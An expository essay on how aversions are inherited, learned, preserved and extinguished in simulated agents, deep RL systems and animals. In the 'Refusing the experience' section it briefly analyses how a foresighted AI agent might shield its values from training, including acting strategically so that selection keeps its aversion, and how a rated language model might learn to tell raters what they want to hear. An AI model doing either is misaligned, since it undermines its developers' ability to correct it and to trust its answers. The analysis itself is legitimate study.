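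Each agent had inherited preferences, which stayed fixed for life, and learned ones, which started at zero and died with it. Ignoring some special cases, the probability of choosing action i was

pᵢ ∝ lᵢ × (1 + gᵢ)

Here l is the learned preference and g the inherited one, each scaled to sum to 1 across the available actions. Because g lies between 0 and 1, an inherited preference could at most double an action's weight, but learning could reduce the weight to zero whatever the value of g.

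That is roughly what happened to mating. It usually used more energy than any other action, so agents learned to avoid it. They still mated occasionally, partly because each had to try it to learn how much energy it used, and partly because they sometimes chose actions at random. But they reproduced only about once every 3,000 steps, while the average age in the population was about 1,000 steps, and after 15,000 steps hardly any agents were left. Even so, they outlasted populations that evolved without learning, which died out after about 1,000 steps.

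The researchers then gave mating a fixed reward, regardless of the energy it used. They compare this reward to an orgasm. The populations survived, even when the reward was zero, because every other action except eating had a negative score.

A tendency to mate is an attraction, but an inborn aversion could disappear in the same way if the reward function didn't measure the harm. For example, the robot could lose an inborn aversion to the plate that slowly damages its wheels.

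In a milder version of the world, where the poison did half as much damage, populations survived with or without learning. Those that evolved without learning got better at choosing edible plants sooner and built up more energy. Learning kept poor foragers alive, which kept their genes in the population. In the harsher world, many agents survived by learning to do nothing and save their energy, without ever learning which plants were safe.

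Griffioen and colleagues set the mating reward by hand, and suggested that the genome could hold it instead, so that evolution could find the right value. The reward would still be fixed within each life. In the simulation in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024), parents adjust their reward settings based on their own experience and pass on the adjusted settings. The population abandoned a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful. An aversion in this kind of reward function has less protection, because a few generations of good experiences with the feared thing could weaken it. Genes don't record experience in this way, though parents can pass on attitudes by teaching.

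### Which fears evolve

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, put the reward function in the genome and left everything else to learning. Prey and predators share a square arena. Every newborn starts with a random neural network and learns to move from scratch, so it can't inherit an instinct to flee. It inherits only four numbers, which set its reward at each step:

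r = w(eat) × food + 0.01 × w(act) × effort + 0.1 × w(prey) × nearness of prey + 0.1 × w(pred) × nearness of predators

Nearness is based on the closest animal of that kind, and is 1 at contact and 0 when none is in range. A prey animal with a w(pred) of −20 therefore loses 2 points of reward for each step a predator is touching it, and fewer when the predator is further away. This means the prey can learn to turn away from distant predators without being caught first.

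All the weights began close to zero. The researchers ran the simulation five times with different random seeds, each time for 10.24 million steps, or about 500 generations of prey. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative w(pred), which amounts to a fear of predators. In the other two, most evolved a positive one, so being near a predator was rewarding.

In both of those runs, the prey had also evolved a strong liking for each other's company. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups gave them some of the protection that fear would have provided. One of the other runs supports this. About halfway through, its prey split into two lineages. One kept to larger groups and mostly had a positive w(pred), while the other had smaller groups, more loners and a stronger tendency to turn away from predators. The two lived side by side for millions of steps before the fearful lineage became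 the larger one. Fear won in three of the five runs, but five runs are too few to tell us much about how often it would win.

When the researchers widened the predators' mouths, making prey easier to catch, the prey evolved more fear (a more negative w(pred)) and a greater liking for company. Faster food regrowth reduced fear, and most prey evolved a positive w(pred), even though there were slightly more predators. This second result is less certain, because extinctions were common when food grew back faster and the researchers used only five of thirteen runs.

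Finally, they replaced the predators with pitfalls that never moved. Falling into one took away 10 units of energy, as much as ten pieces of food provide. The agents died out in two of seven runs. In the other five, no fear of pitfalls evolved. The weight on being near one became positive every time, which means evolution had installed an attraction to them.

Food tended to collect around the pitfalls, so an agent drawn to them ate better, and Kanagawa and Doya suspect that this kept a fear of pitfalls from evolving. Many agents died close to pitfalls, but some survived three or four falls. The researchers also point out that pitfalls don't hunt or multiply, and that one fall wouldn't kill a well-fed agent. The pitfalls differed from the predators in all these respects at once, so the experiment can't show which difference kept fear from evolving.

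The reward function also had no separate term for pain. An agent that lost 10 units of energy in a fall received no penalty for the fall itself. Agents could evolve an aversion only to being near a pitfall, which would also have kept them away from the food. Real animals can dislike a burn without disliking everything near the fire. If these agents could have inherited a penalty for the damage alone, they might have evolved one and learned to steer between the pitfalls.

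Evolution therefore installs an aversion to a signal of harm only if the signal is a poor guide to food and the animal has no better defence, such as living in a herd. If food usually lay beside hot plates and burns were rarely fatal, animals might evolve to like the red glow while still hating to be burned.

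## Can an aversion last because it keeps the agent away from the evidence?

An inherited aversion can be wrong for the world an animal is born into. Suppose a species has evolved to fear the red glow of hot plates, and one animal grows up where every glowing plate is cold. It could find this out by touching one, but the fear keeps it from touching any. Learning could easily remove the fear, but the fear lasts because the animal never has the experience it would need to learn from.

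### How long a mistake can last

The robot that starts with an estimate of −10 for a plate that is now safe needs 23 crossings to change its preference. How long this takes depends on how the robot explores. Many simple agents take the action they estimate to be best most of the time and a random one otherwise. If the robot chooses randomly among five actions on 5% of its visits to the plate, it crosses on 1% of its visits, so 23 crossings take about 2,300 visits.

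Designers often reduce exploration as an agent gains experience. Suppose the robot picks at random with probability one on its first visit, one half on its second, one third on its third, and so on. It would need roughly 10^50 visits to expect 23 crossings. The guarantee that Q-learning eventually corrects any starting value still applies to this robot, but it's of no practical use.

Other agents try an action less often the worse it looks. Under one common rule, if staying put has a value of 0, the odds of crossing are exp(Q) to 1. At −10, the robot crosses about once in 22,000 visits. Each crossing raises the estimate and makes the next one more likely. All 23 crossings take about 34,000 visits, nearly two-thirds of them spent waiting for the first. Starting from −20, the first crossing alone would take about 485 million visits. A stronger aversion takes only a few more crossings to unlearn,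 but under this rule the wait for the first crossing grows exponentially with the aversion's strength.

The opposite mistake doesn't last, because an agent that overrates the plate keeps crossing it and discovers the error. The organization theorists Jerker Denrell and James March described this imbalance in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. In their models, learners that repeat whatever has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options. Slower or less precise learning reduced the bias.

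A small example shows how large the effect can be. Let crossing pay +2 or −1 with equal chances, so that it is worth 0.5 on average, while staying put pays 0. A robot with no aversion at all keeps crossing until its average so far is negative, then stops for good. Half of all such robots lose 1 on their first crossing and never cross again. The others may still have a bad run later. Let q be the probability that a robot's total ever falls 1 below its present level. A loss does this at once, while after a gain of 2 the total has to fall by 1 three times:

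q = ½ + ½q³

The applicable solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, so about 62% of the robots eventually abandon the better option permanently. An agent with an installed aversion starts life in the same position as the robots that have abandoned that option.

### Dogs that kept jumping

*The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain* (Melzack, 1954) pointed out that a burnt child goes on dreading the fire after a single burn. Psychologists in the mid-twentieth century expected an avoidance response to fade unless the animal occasionally felt the pain again. In 1953 Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published an experiment on this with dogs. They gave each dog a signal followed by a strong electric shock, until it learned to avoid the shock by jumping over a barrier at the signal. They then kept giving the signal without any shocks, and by Melzack's account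 the dogs went on jumping, unchanged, through all 200 test trials.

A dog that always jumps in time never finds out what would happen if it stayed. It may also no longer be afraid. About ten trials after training ended, the dogs were jumping before their bodies had time to react to the signal, and most kept jumping long after every bodily sign of fear had gone. *Avoidance learning* treats this as one of the strongest objections to the theory that fear drives each act of avoidance. The dogs' behaviour makes sense if jumping no longer depends on fear. The dog expects jumping to keep it safe, and each jump confirms this, so it has no error to learn from and the habit doesn't change.

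Solomon's group also tried blocking the jump with a sheet of glass, which forced the dogs to stay and get the evidence that the shocks had stopped. Accounts of the result conflict. *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior* (Wyrwicka, 1980) reports that the dogs stopped trying to jump only while the glass was there. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015) reports that seven of nine dogs stopped jumping after the glass was removed. Later studies with rats and weaker shocks gave clearer results. Rats that had to stay put for a while gave up avoidance sooner than rats that didn't.

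A cleaner test gives two groups the same harmless signals but lets only one group avoid them. Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009) ran such a test with people in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*. They paired neutral signals with electric shocks and taught the participants to press a button that prevented the shock. Then they repeatedly presented one of the signals without shocks and let only one group press the button. Finally, they tested everybody without the button. The group that had already gone without it no longer expected a shock, and their skin conductance, a measure of arousal, had fallen. Those who had been able to press it still expected the shock and still reacted strongly. Lovibond and colleagues call this "protection from extinction". The participants had learned this fear in the laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show how well avoidance protects an inborn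 fear, though the mechanism doesn't depend on where the fear came from.

Avoiding during the safe period seems to cause the damage, and a past habit of avoiding doesn't by itself impair learning. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* compared rats that had learned to avoid shocks with rats that had received matching shocks they couldn't control. Across three experiments, both groups lost their fear of the signal at similar rates.

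Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because avoidance sometimes returns after the agent has seen the evidence. In their first experiment, Vervliet and Indekeu taught 20 people that a blue lamp meant a shock and that clicking a button would cancel it. They then removed both the button and the shocks for 8 or 12 showings of the lamp. Fear rose sharply at first and then faded. When the button came back, people started clicking it again, though somewhat less than before. Clicking had no downside, so a cautious person might do it without any real fear. That explanation doesn't fit another experiment Vervliet and Indekeu describe, in which hungry rats had to leave their food to escape shocks by standing on a platform. After the rats had completely lost their fear of the signal, they still went back to the platform when the experimenters returned it.

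*Measuring maladaptive avoidance* suggests that this kind of avoidance may have become a habit that uses different brain circuits from fear. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes an anxious strain of rats that avoid shocks so reliably that they can't notice when the shocks stop. Even when these rats avoid less by the end of a session, they avoid again on the first trial of the next.

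Researchers also disagree about whether avoidance strengthens itself. Wyrwicka argues that it does, because responding ends the signal and the relief is a reward. She cites an experiment in which the signal stayed on until the dog had gone 10 seconds without responding. The dogs lost the response after four sessions, 46 trials in all. But during those 10 seconds, each dog also did nothing and got no shock, so the experiment can't show whether the response faded because it no longer brought relief or because the dogs learned that the signal was safe. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues argue from reinforcement learning theory that avoidance can slow the correction of a belief but can't strengthen it (*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, 2018).

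They also describe a patient who got the evidence while still avoiding what she feared. She was afraid to enter coffee shops because she believed everyone in them dressed very well and would mock her clothes. In therapy she decided to stand outside one for an hour, out of sight, and write down what people were wearing. Most were dressed casually, and she soon started going in. An animal that can watch others cross the plate, or see that snow settles on it without melting, could likewise correct its fear from a distance.

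### Networks that forget what they avoid

If an agent keeps its estimates in a table, its aversion stays the same while it keeps away, because the entry for crossing changes only when the agent crosses. Dogs' memories can also last a long time. Wyrwicka cites observations by the physiologist W. Horsley Gantt in which dogs' hearts still reacted to a signal months or even years after the last shock. But in a neural network, avoiding something can destroy the aversion to it, because learning about other things changes the weights they share.

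Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that deep Q-networks (DQNs) can lose a learned aversion because they avoid the catastrophe that taught it. DQNs were a standard type of agent when the work first appeared in 2016. A DQN uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and trains it on samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer. Once the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, it stops adding catastrophes to the buffer, and new experiences replace the old ones. Training on everything else then shifts the shared weights, and the agent may return to the catastrophe. A buffer that never discards anything only delays this, because catastrophes become a tiny share of its contents. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem either. The penalty is still in the reward function, but the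 network no longer predicts it, and the agent has to incur it again to relearn it.

Their simplest example is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1, and each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise. The reward at each step is s, so it is highest at the right end, but a player who goes past either end falls off and dies. The agent can do well by moving left above some value of s and right below it. The DQN soon learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, off the cliff. The rewards rise all the way to the edge, so once the network had forgotten the fall, its remaining experience suggested that further right was always better. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DQNs kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

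The researchers' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network with its own memory. Whenever the agent hits a catastrophe, the last k situations before it go into a danger buffer, and the earlier ones from that run go into a safe buffer. The second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers from each. It learns to output F(s), an estimate of the probability that situation s leads to a catastrophe within k steps. When an action takes the agent from s to s′, the DQN now adjusts its estimate for that action towards

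r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best next action, and the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep them all, so half of the fear model's training examples come from just before a catastrophe, however long ago the last one was.

In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a longer warning. With a small k, some agents kept the pole up for millions of steps, but others went on failing because their fear models reacted only in the last five moves, too late to recover. With k raised to 20, the agents did far better than plain DQNs. Replaying old catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN gave no improvement, so the early warning seems to matter as well as the memory of past catastrophes.

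Lipton and colleagues also tried three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents with a fear model scored more and died less. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with a fear model learned to cross. In Seaquest, the fear model raised the score, but the agent died about as often as before. They suspect that it was trading lives for points. If so, the agent still had the fear, but the points outweighed it.

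A permanent penalty could make an agent too timid, and their main theorem limits that cost. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task, π∗, is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time. Write η for a policy's average reward without the fear penalty, and π̃ for the best policy with it. Then

η(π̃) ≥ η(π∗) − λε

The fear penalty would lower π∗'s score by at most λε. Since π̃ is the best policy under that penalty, it scores at least as well there as π∗ does, and removing the penalty can't lower its score. Without the penalty, π̃ therefore scores at most λε below π∗. With λ = 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε = 1%, that is a loss of at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40 the bound is 0.4, which would be a heavy loss. The theorem assumes an accurate fear model, but a second theorem shows that the loss from the model's errors shrinks as it trains on more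 examples. Neither theorem proves that the agent will avoid catastrophes.

These networks were small, with a single layer of 128 hidden units in the two toy tasks, so we can infer little about larger agents from their failure rates. But the mechanism can occur in any agent that has shared weights and learns from data produced by its own behaviour.

Intrinsic fear can also keep the agent from learning that a danger has gone. If somebody builds a fence along the cliff, the danger buffer still holds all the old falls. Because the agent stays away from the edge, it collects no safe examples there, and its outdated fear can last indefinitely.

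### Refusing the experience

An agent that can predict how it will learn might preserve an aversion deliberately, which neither the dogs nor the DQNs were trying to do. People do this with addictive drugs. Somebody may refuse heroin because they expect to like it so much that they would stop caring about their family and work. Judged by what they care about now, that is a terrible result, however rewarding the drug would be. An agent that explored everything would have to try every such drug many times, and would also have to do things that would destroy it, such as dropping an anvil on its own head. Any agent that lives long therefore has to choose what to explore, and it can use the same foresight to avoid both the anvil and the drug.

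This protects an aversion only if the agent has come to care about the avoided thing itself. A robot that cares only about reward would welcome a trial crossing, because a more accurate estimate helps it get more reward. But a robot that cares about staying off hot plates would refuse the trial if it predicted that a few good meals on the far side would change its mind.

The agent also has to be able to avoid the experiences that would change it. It can do this if reward conflicts with its values only in rare, recognisable situations, such as the offer of a drug, but not if the two differ slightly almost everywhere. For example, a language model that learns from human ratings might earn a little more on nearly every answer by working out what the rater wants to hear, so training would constantly push it to do that. But a small, steady advantage doesn't always change the model's policy, since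 other features of training, such as a penalty on complicated solutions, may favour the policy it already has.

Whether refusing protects the aversion depends on how the training works. If each reward strengthens whatever motives led to the action, the robot protects its aversion by staying off the plate. But if training compares whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, a robot that refuses to cross is likely to be replaced by one that likes crossing. A foresighted robot might then cross in order to preserve its aversion.

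The argument therefore fits adult humans best, since they can foresee some of the changes and largely choose their own experiences. It could also fit an AI agent that keeps learning while it works and chooses what to try. It doesn't fit a robot whose designer makes it act at random 5% of the time, because that robot will cross the plate whatever it foresees. A language model in ordinary fine-tuning has no more choice than the robot, because the developer picks the examples.

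## Does extinction erase a learned fear or only suppress it?

An experimenter can shut an animal in a box where it can't avoid the thing it fears, so that it is sure to get evidence that the thing is harmless. The fear then usually fades, but it often comes back.

### Fear as a single number

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, conditioned rats to fear a 20-second tone by playing it three times, each time ending with a half-second foot shock. Rats freeze when they expect a shock, so the share of the tone a rat spends motionless measures its fear. The next day, one group went through extinction, hearing the tone 24 times with no shocks. During the last four tones, these rats still froze for 24% of the time in one experiment and 13% in another.

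The best-known rule for this kind of learning, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, is nearly the same as the robot's rule for correcting its estimate of the hot plate. Let w be the strength of the association between tone and shock, and let r be 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. When the tone is the only signal, w changes after each trial like this:

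w ← w + η(r − w)

The difference r − w is the prediction error, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.3, three pairings raise w from 0 to 0.66, and 24 tones without a shock lower it to about 0.0001. The model thus assumes that extinction returns the rat to its state before training. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this assumption "extinction is unlearning" and describes it as widely rejected.

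Experiments contradict all four of the rule's predictions. Under the rule, w wouldn't change after a month's wait, in a different box, or after a shock without the tone, and a new pairing would raise w to 0.3, as the first one did.

### Four ways for a fear to return

Extinguished fear can return with time alone, which researchers call spontaneous recovery. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, Haubrich, Machado and colleagues (2017) taught rats to fear a box by shocking them in it, then left them there for half an hour without shocks. The next day the rats froze little. When separate groups of six to nine rats were tested again 7, 14, 21 or 28 days later, fear had returned only at 21 and 28 days, so a two-week study would have missed it. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) covered 242 studies in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery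 in human fear conditioning* and found that the most common wait before retesting people was about a day. Learned taste aversions recover too. Mickley and colleagues (2009) explain that rats avoid a new taste if sickness followed it, accept it again after enough harmless exposures, and then start avoiding it again after a break.

Moving the animal can also bring the fear back, an effect called renewal. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, gave 11 mice five pairings of a tone and a shock in one box. A month later, the mice heard the tone without shocks in a second box, 12 times a day for two days. Back in the first box, they froze more than they had at the end of extinction. Fear can also return in a place the animal has never seen. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning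 to Anxiety Treatment*, add that a change in internal state, such as having had caffeine, can bring it back too. An animal seems to apply what it learned in conditioning more widely than what it learned in extinction.

In reinstatement, a shock without the tone revives fear of the tone. The day after extinction, Gershman and colleagues gave eight rats two shocks without the tone. A day later, these rats froze for 54% of the tone, up from 13% at the end of extinction. Some of this freezing may have been fear of the box, because they also froze more before the tone began than rats given a gentler form of extinction.

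The fourth sign is rapid relearning. Haubrich and colleagues gave 12 rats a weak shock at the end of a test, and the rats were afraid again the next day. Another 12 rats, which had earlier received a memory-strengthening drug just after a brief reminder of extinction, needed three such shocks before their fear returned. All the rats had been conditioned, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster they learned than untrained rats would have. As *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* points out, relearning is the only one of the four tests that lets researchers compare a pairing's effect before and after extinction.

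Haubrich and colleagues also found more direct evidence of two separate memories. When an animal recalls something, the memory can become unstable for a few hours, and the brain has to make new proteins to store it again. Drugs that block protein production can disrupt this process, called reconsolidation. The researchers returned rats to the box for three minutes, then injected them with either such a drug or an inactive solution. The next day, the drug had reduced fear in rats that had not been through extinction and increased it in rats that had. The simplest explanation is that the drug damaged whichever memory determined the rats' behavior at the time. In the second group this was the memory of extinction, so the old fear returned. Researchers disagree about what else these drugs do to the brain, but a general side effect would be unlikely to reduce fear in one group and increase it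 in the other.

### Where the brain stores the fear, and what holds it back

The amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the brain, stores the learned fear. Carpenter and colleagues describe how signals about the tone and the shock meet in its lateral nucleus. Pairing the two changes the connections there, until the tone alone can activate the central nucleus, which triggers freezing and raises blood pressure through the hypothalamus and brainstem.

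Suppressing the fear depends on part of the prefrontal cortex, called the infralimbic cortex in rodents. *Backward conditioning reveals flexibility in infralimbic cortex inhibitory memories* (2026) reviews experiments in which disrupting this area during extinction led to more fear in later tests, while stimulating it helped animals recall extinction. In the amygdala, clusters of inhibitory neurons called intercalated cells sit between the nuclei where the fear is learned and the central nucleus, which produces the fear response. According to *How Fear Memory is Updated* (2025), one cluster responds during a state of fear and another during a state of extinction. The second cluster acts on the part of the central nucleus that projects to a brainstem area involved in freezing, so it probably weakens the fear response.

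The hippocampus supplies information about context, which helps the prefrontal cortex recall extinction in the place where it happened. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may also help renew the fear in the place where conditioning happened.

*Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* (2025) describes an experiment that followed many individual amygdala neurons at once in mice for a week. During conditioning, the neurons' response to the tone became more like their response to the shock. During extinction, the two became less alike, but the response to the tone moved towards a new pattern instead of its original one. Extinction therefore didn't simply return the neurons to their starting state, though some of the old connections may still have weakened.

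*Heterogeneous plasticity of amygdala interneurons in associative learning and extinction* (2025) followed the amygdala's own inhibitory neurons in a similar way. Their responses also changed during conditioning and extinction, in ways that differed between cell types. So the amygdala itself changes during extinction, as well as receiving inhibition from the prefrontal cortex. Researchers still don't know exactly what an animal learns in extinction.

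### Does any of the fear disappear?

*Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* gives two reasons to think that extinction also weakens the original memory. Fear usually returns only in part, and extinction causes changes at synapses that resemble a reversal of earlier strengthening. The partial return is weak evidence, because the extinction memory still exists and may be suppressing the rest of the fear. The synaptic changes are better evidence, but relapse shows that enough of the old connections survive to bring the fear back.

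Extinction comes closest to erasure in very young animals. Malik, Park and Kim (2023), in *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents*, review experiments on 18-day-old rats. After extinction, males showed no renewal, reinstatement or spontaneous recovery. Females showed all three, although they had learned and lost the fear at the same rate as the males. The prefrontal cortex and hippocampus play a smaller part in extinction in young males than in older ones, which may explain why the young males' fear doesn't return. But the hippocampus doesn't seem to explain the difference between the sexes, because that difference remained when researchers temporarily switched off the hippocampus during extinction.

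Even so, the absence of relapse doesn't prove erasure. Malik and colleagues also describe middle-aged mice (11 months old) that showed no reinstatement, while middle-aged males with access to a running wheel from eight months of age did. Whether a fear returns may therefore depend partly on the animal's physical condition.

In 2009 Marie Monfils and colleagues reported a way to prevent relapse in adult rats by using the unstable period after recall. A day after conditioning, they played the tone once without a shock, waited, and then started ordinary extinction. The fear didn't return if extinction took place within the unstable period, which lasts about six hours, but it did if extinction took place later. This is puzzling, because the single tone differs from the first trial of any extinction session only in the pause that follows it.

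In *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (2010), Schiller, Monfils and colleagues reported the same effect in 65 people. The participants learned that one coloured square sometimes came with a shock to the wrist. The next day, one group saw the square once as a reminder ten minutes before extinction, a second saw it six hours before, and a third got no reminder. A day later, fear had returned in the second and third groups but not in the first. About a year later, 19 people came back and received four shocks. Fear returned in the 11 from the second and third groups but not in the eight from the first. In a separate experiment, 18 people learned to fear two squares and saw only one of them as a reminder before extinction. Only their fear of the other square returned.

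Zimmermann and Bach (2020), in *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance*, repeated the two-signal experiment with 71 people. Fear returned equally for both signals, measured by either pupil size or skin conductance. They note that Schiller and colleagues had excluded about three-quarters of the participants in that experiment and had not reported a direct comparison of the two signals. Applying the same exclusion rules to their own data didn't change their result. Their study was large enough to detect a halving of the fear but could have missed a smaller effect. An earlier meta-analysis had found a small to moderate benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, although none of the studies that used pictures of spiders or snakes found one.

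Results in rodents conflict as well. A reminder before extinction reduced reinstatement in an experiment on 84 rats (Auchter, Shumake and colleagues, 2017, *Preventing the return of fear using reconsolidation updating and methylene blue*). But it increased renewal and reinstatement in the six experiments of *Effects of recent exposure to a conditioned stimulus on extinction*. Huang and colleagues found that the method kept month-old fears from returning only if the mice had explored an unfamiliar arena two hours before the reminder.

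Even where the method works, it may do so without rewriting the fear. *Memory retrieval before or after extinction reduces recovery of fear* reports that in adolescent rats a reminder also helped when it came after extinction, so that the memory became unstable only once extinction was over. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025) found that people could lose a fear within 30 minutes, before reconsolidation should have finished, apparently through a different mechanism from the one at work a day later.

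Blocking reconsolidation with drugs has also proved difficult. In *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, a laboratory failed to repeat its own earlier success with propranolol. The comparison groups hadn't clearly kept their fear either, so the failure is hard to interpret. Retrieval before extinction seems to reduce relapse under some conditions, but there is no good evidence yet that it erases a fear.

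### When a change looks like a new situation

In 2010 Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv proposed that animals sort their experiences by hidden, or latent, causes, which would explain why ordinary extinction leaves the fear in place. A rat that hears tones with shocks one day and tones without shocks the next could revise a single belief about tones. Or it could infer that there are two situations, one dangerous and one safe, and store what it learns about each separately. That inference would be correct, since the experimenter has changed the rules.

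*The computational nature of memory modification* turns this idea into a model in which each cause k has its own association wₖ. Before the outcome of a trial, each cause gets a score:

old cause: the sum of 1/(time since trial) over all the trials it explained

new cause: a constant, α

A cause that has explained many recent trials therefore gets a high score. The model then multiplies each score by how well that cause predicted the outcome, and rescales the results into probabilities, qₖ. Finally, it corrects each association by

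wₖ ← wₖ + ηqₖ(r − wₖ)

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, except that a cause learns less from a trial the less likely it is to be responsible.

Suppose that ten pairings, one minute apart, have raised w to 1. On the next trial, the old cause has a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93, while a new cause, which predicts no shock, has a score of α, here 0.1. If no shock comes, the old cause's prediction is off by 1. If errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.1, this error multiplies the old cause's score by exp(−5), or 0.0067. The old cause then has a probability of only 16%, so w falls by just 0.16η.

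If a half-strength shock comes instead, the predictions from both causes are off by 0.5, so the shock isn't evidence for one cause over the other. The old cause has a probability of 97%, and w falls by 0.48η. This smaller surprise weakens the old fear about three times as much as the larger one does.

The same formula predicts relapse. Suppose conditioning and extinction were a day apart and had equal numbers of trials. One day after extinction, the safe cause scores twice as high as the dangerous one. After 30 days the ratio is only 31 to 30, so the tone signals danger almost as strongly as safety. A fresh shock, or a return to the box where the shocks happened, adds evidence for the dangerous cause. In the model, waiting alone can never make the dangerous cause more likely than the safe one, so spontaneous recovery should always be incomplete. It usually is, but a few reports describe apparently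 full recovery, which the model can't explain.

The model could also explain Monfils's result. If the fear isn't too strong, a rat that hears a single tone without a shock attributes that trial to the old cause. During the pause, the rat keeps revising its beliefs about the trial, which lowers w further. Extinction then begins with smaller prediction errors, so the rat is more likely to go on changing the old memory. This explanation depends on an assumption about what rats do during the pause, and the modellers allowed three rounds of revision because that number fitted the data best.

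Gershman and colleagues tested this more directly by making the change gradual. They gave a second group of rats the same 24 tones, but added shocks to tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. A third group got the same number of shocks in roughly the reverse pattern. No group got shocks with the last nine tones. The table shows what share of the tone each group spent frozen at the end of extinction and in the later test.

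| Extinction | Before and after two fresh shocks | Before and after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13% → 54% | 24% → 28% |
| Gradual | 26% → 32% | 30% → 22% |
| Reverse | 23% → 56% | 27% → 34% |

The gradual and reverse groups received the same number of shocks during extinction, so the order must have made the difference. The effect was large after fresh shocks but small after 30 days. *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) corrected an error in the analysis of the 30-day experiment. The main result held, but both groups shocked during extinction froze more the next day than at the end of extinction, while the standard group didn't. Gradual extinction seems to have worked less well at first and better later.

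In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (2024), Kennedy, Lee and colleagues weakened the shocks instead of making them rarer. They used 0.8 milliamps in conditioning, then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive days, and then none. Two weeks later, these rats froze less than rats given standard extinction. In a second experiment, the two-week difference wasn't statistically significant, but the difference after a fresh shock was. The same weak shocks in a scrambled order didn't have this benefit, so the gradual decline mattered. The groups had only eight rats each. Gershman and colleagues also mention an older experiment on rabbits in which responses recovered even though the shocks had gradually weakened.

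There is less evidence from people. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tested 31 people who had learned to expect an air blast with a virtual spider or scorpion, and found that less fear returned after gradual extinction. *The effect of gradual extinction training* (2024) was designed to test renewal, but its gradual group was still afraid at the end of extinction, so the study could not measure renewal in that group.

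### Learned fears and inborn ones

Ordinary extinction in an adult animal probably suppresses a learned fear rather than erasing it. Regular harmless exposure can keep the fear suppressed for longer. Haubrich and colleagues put rats back in the harmless box for three minutes on days 7, 14 and 21 after the first test. By day 28, fear had returned in rats without these visits, but not in the rats that had them. An animal that has lost its learned fear of a hot plate's glow might stay calm if it crosses the unplugged plate every week, but become afraid again after a month away.

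Inborn aversions may behave differently from learned fears. The latent-cause model explains the relapse of a learned fear by the animal's inference that the situation in which it learned the fear has returned. A rat doesn't learn its dislike of fox odour in a particular place or time, so there is no conditioning box to return it to and no earlier set of trials for it to attribute to an old cause.

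Extinction also works by leaving out something the animal expects. When a rat expects a shock after a tone and none comes, it can learn from the error in its prediction. But the smell of a fox may frighten a rat without making it expect anything, and if so, smelling it safely produces no such error. Extinction can't remove the aversion to burns this way either, because touching hot metal hurts every time.

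Zimmermann and Bach note that people learn to fear pictures of spiders and snakes faster than neutral pictures and lose the fear more slowly. This suggests that inherited tendencies could matter even for learned fears. Inborn fears may also depend on different circuits from learned ones, in which case the infralimbic cortex might not suppress them in the same way.

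## Can an innate fear be unlearned, and where in the brain does the change lie?

Harmless exposure can greatly weaken an animal's response to an innate fear, in mice in as little as nine minutes. Most of the evidence concerns mice's fear of birds of prey. When a dark disc expands on a screen overhead, as a diving hawk's shape would, a laboratory mouse usually runs for shelter or freezes, although it has never encountered a hawk.

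### A reflex that works without the cortex

The mouse may react within a quarter of a second. According to *The neural circuits of innate fear*, this leaves little time for processing and suggests that signals from the eye reach the brainstem directly. They go to the superior colliculus, at the top of the midbrain. Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues (2022), in *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, explain that activity there increases as the disc looks more threatening. If the activity is strong enough, it pushes cells in the periaqueductal gray (PAG), deeper in the midbrain, over a threshold, and the mouse runs.

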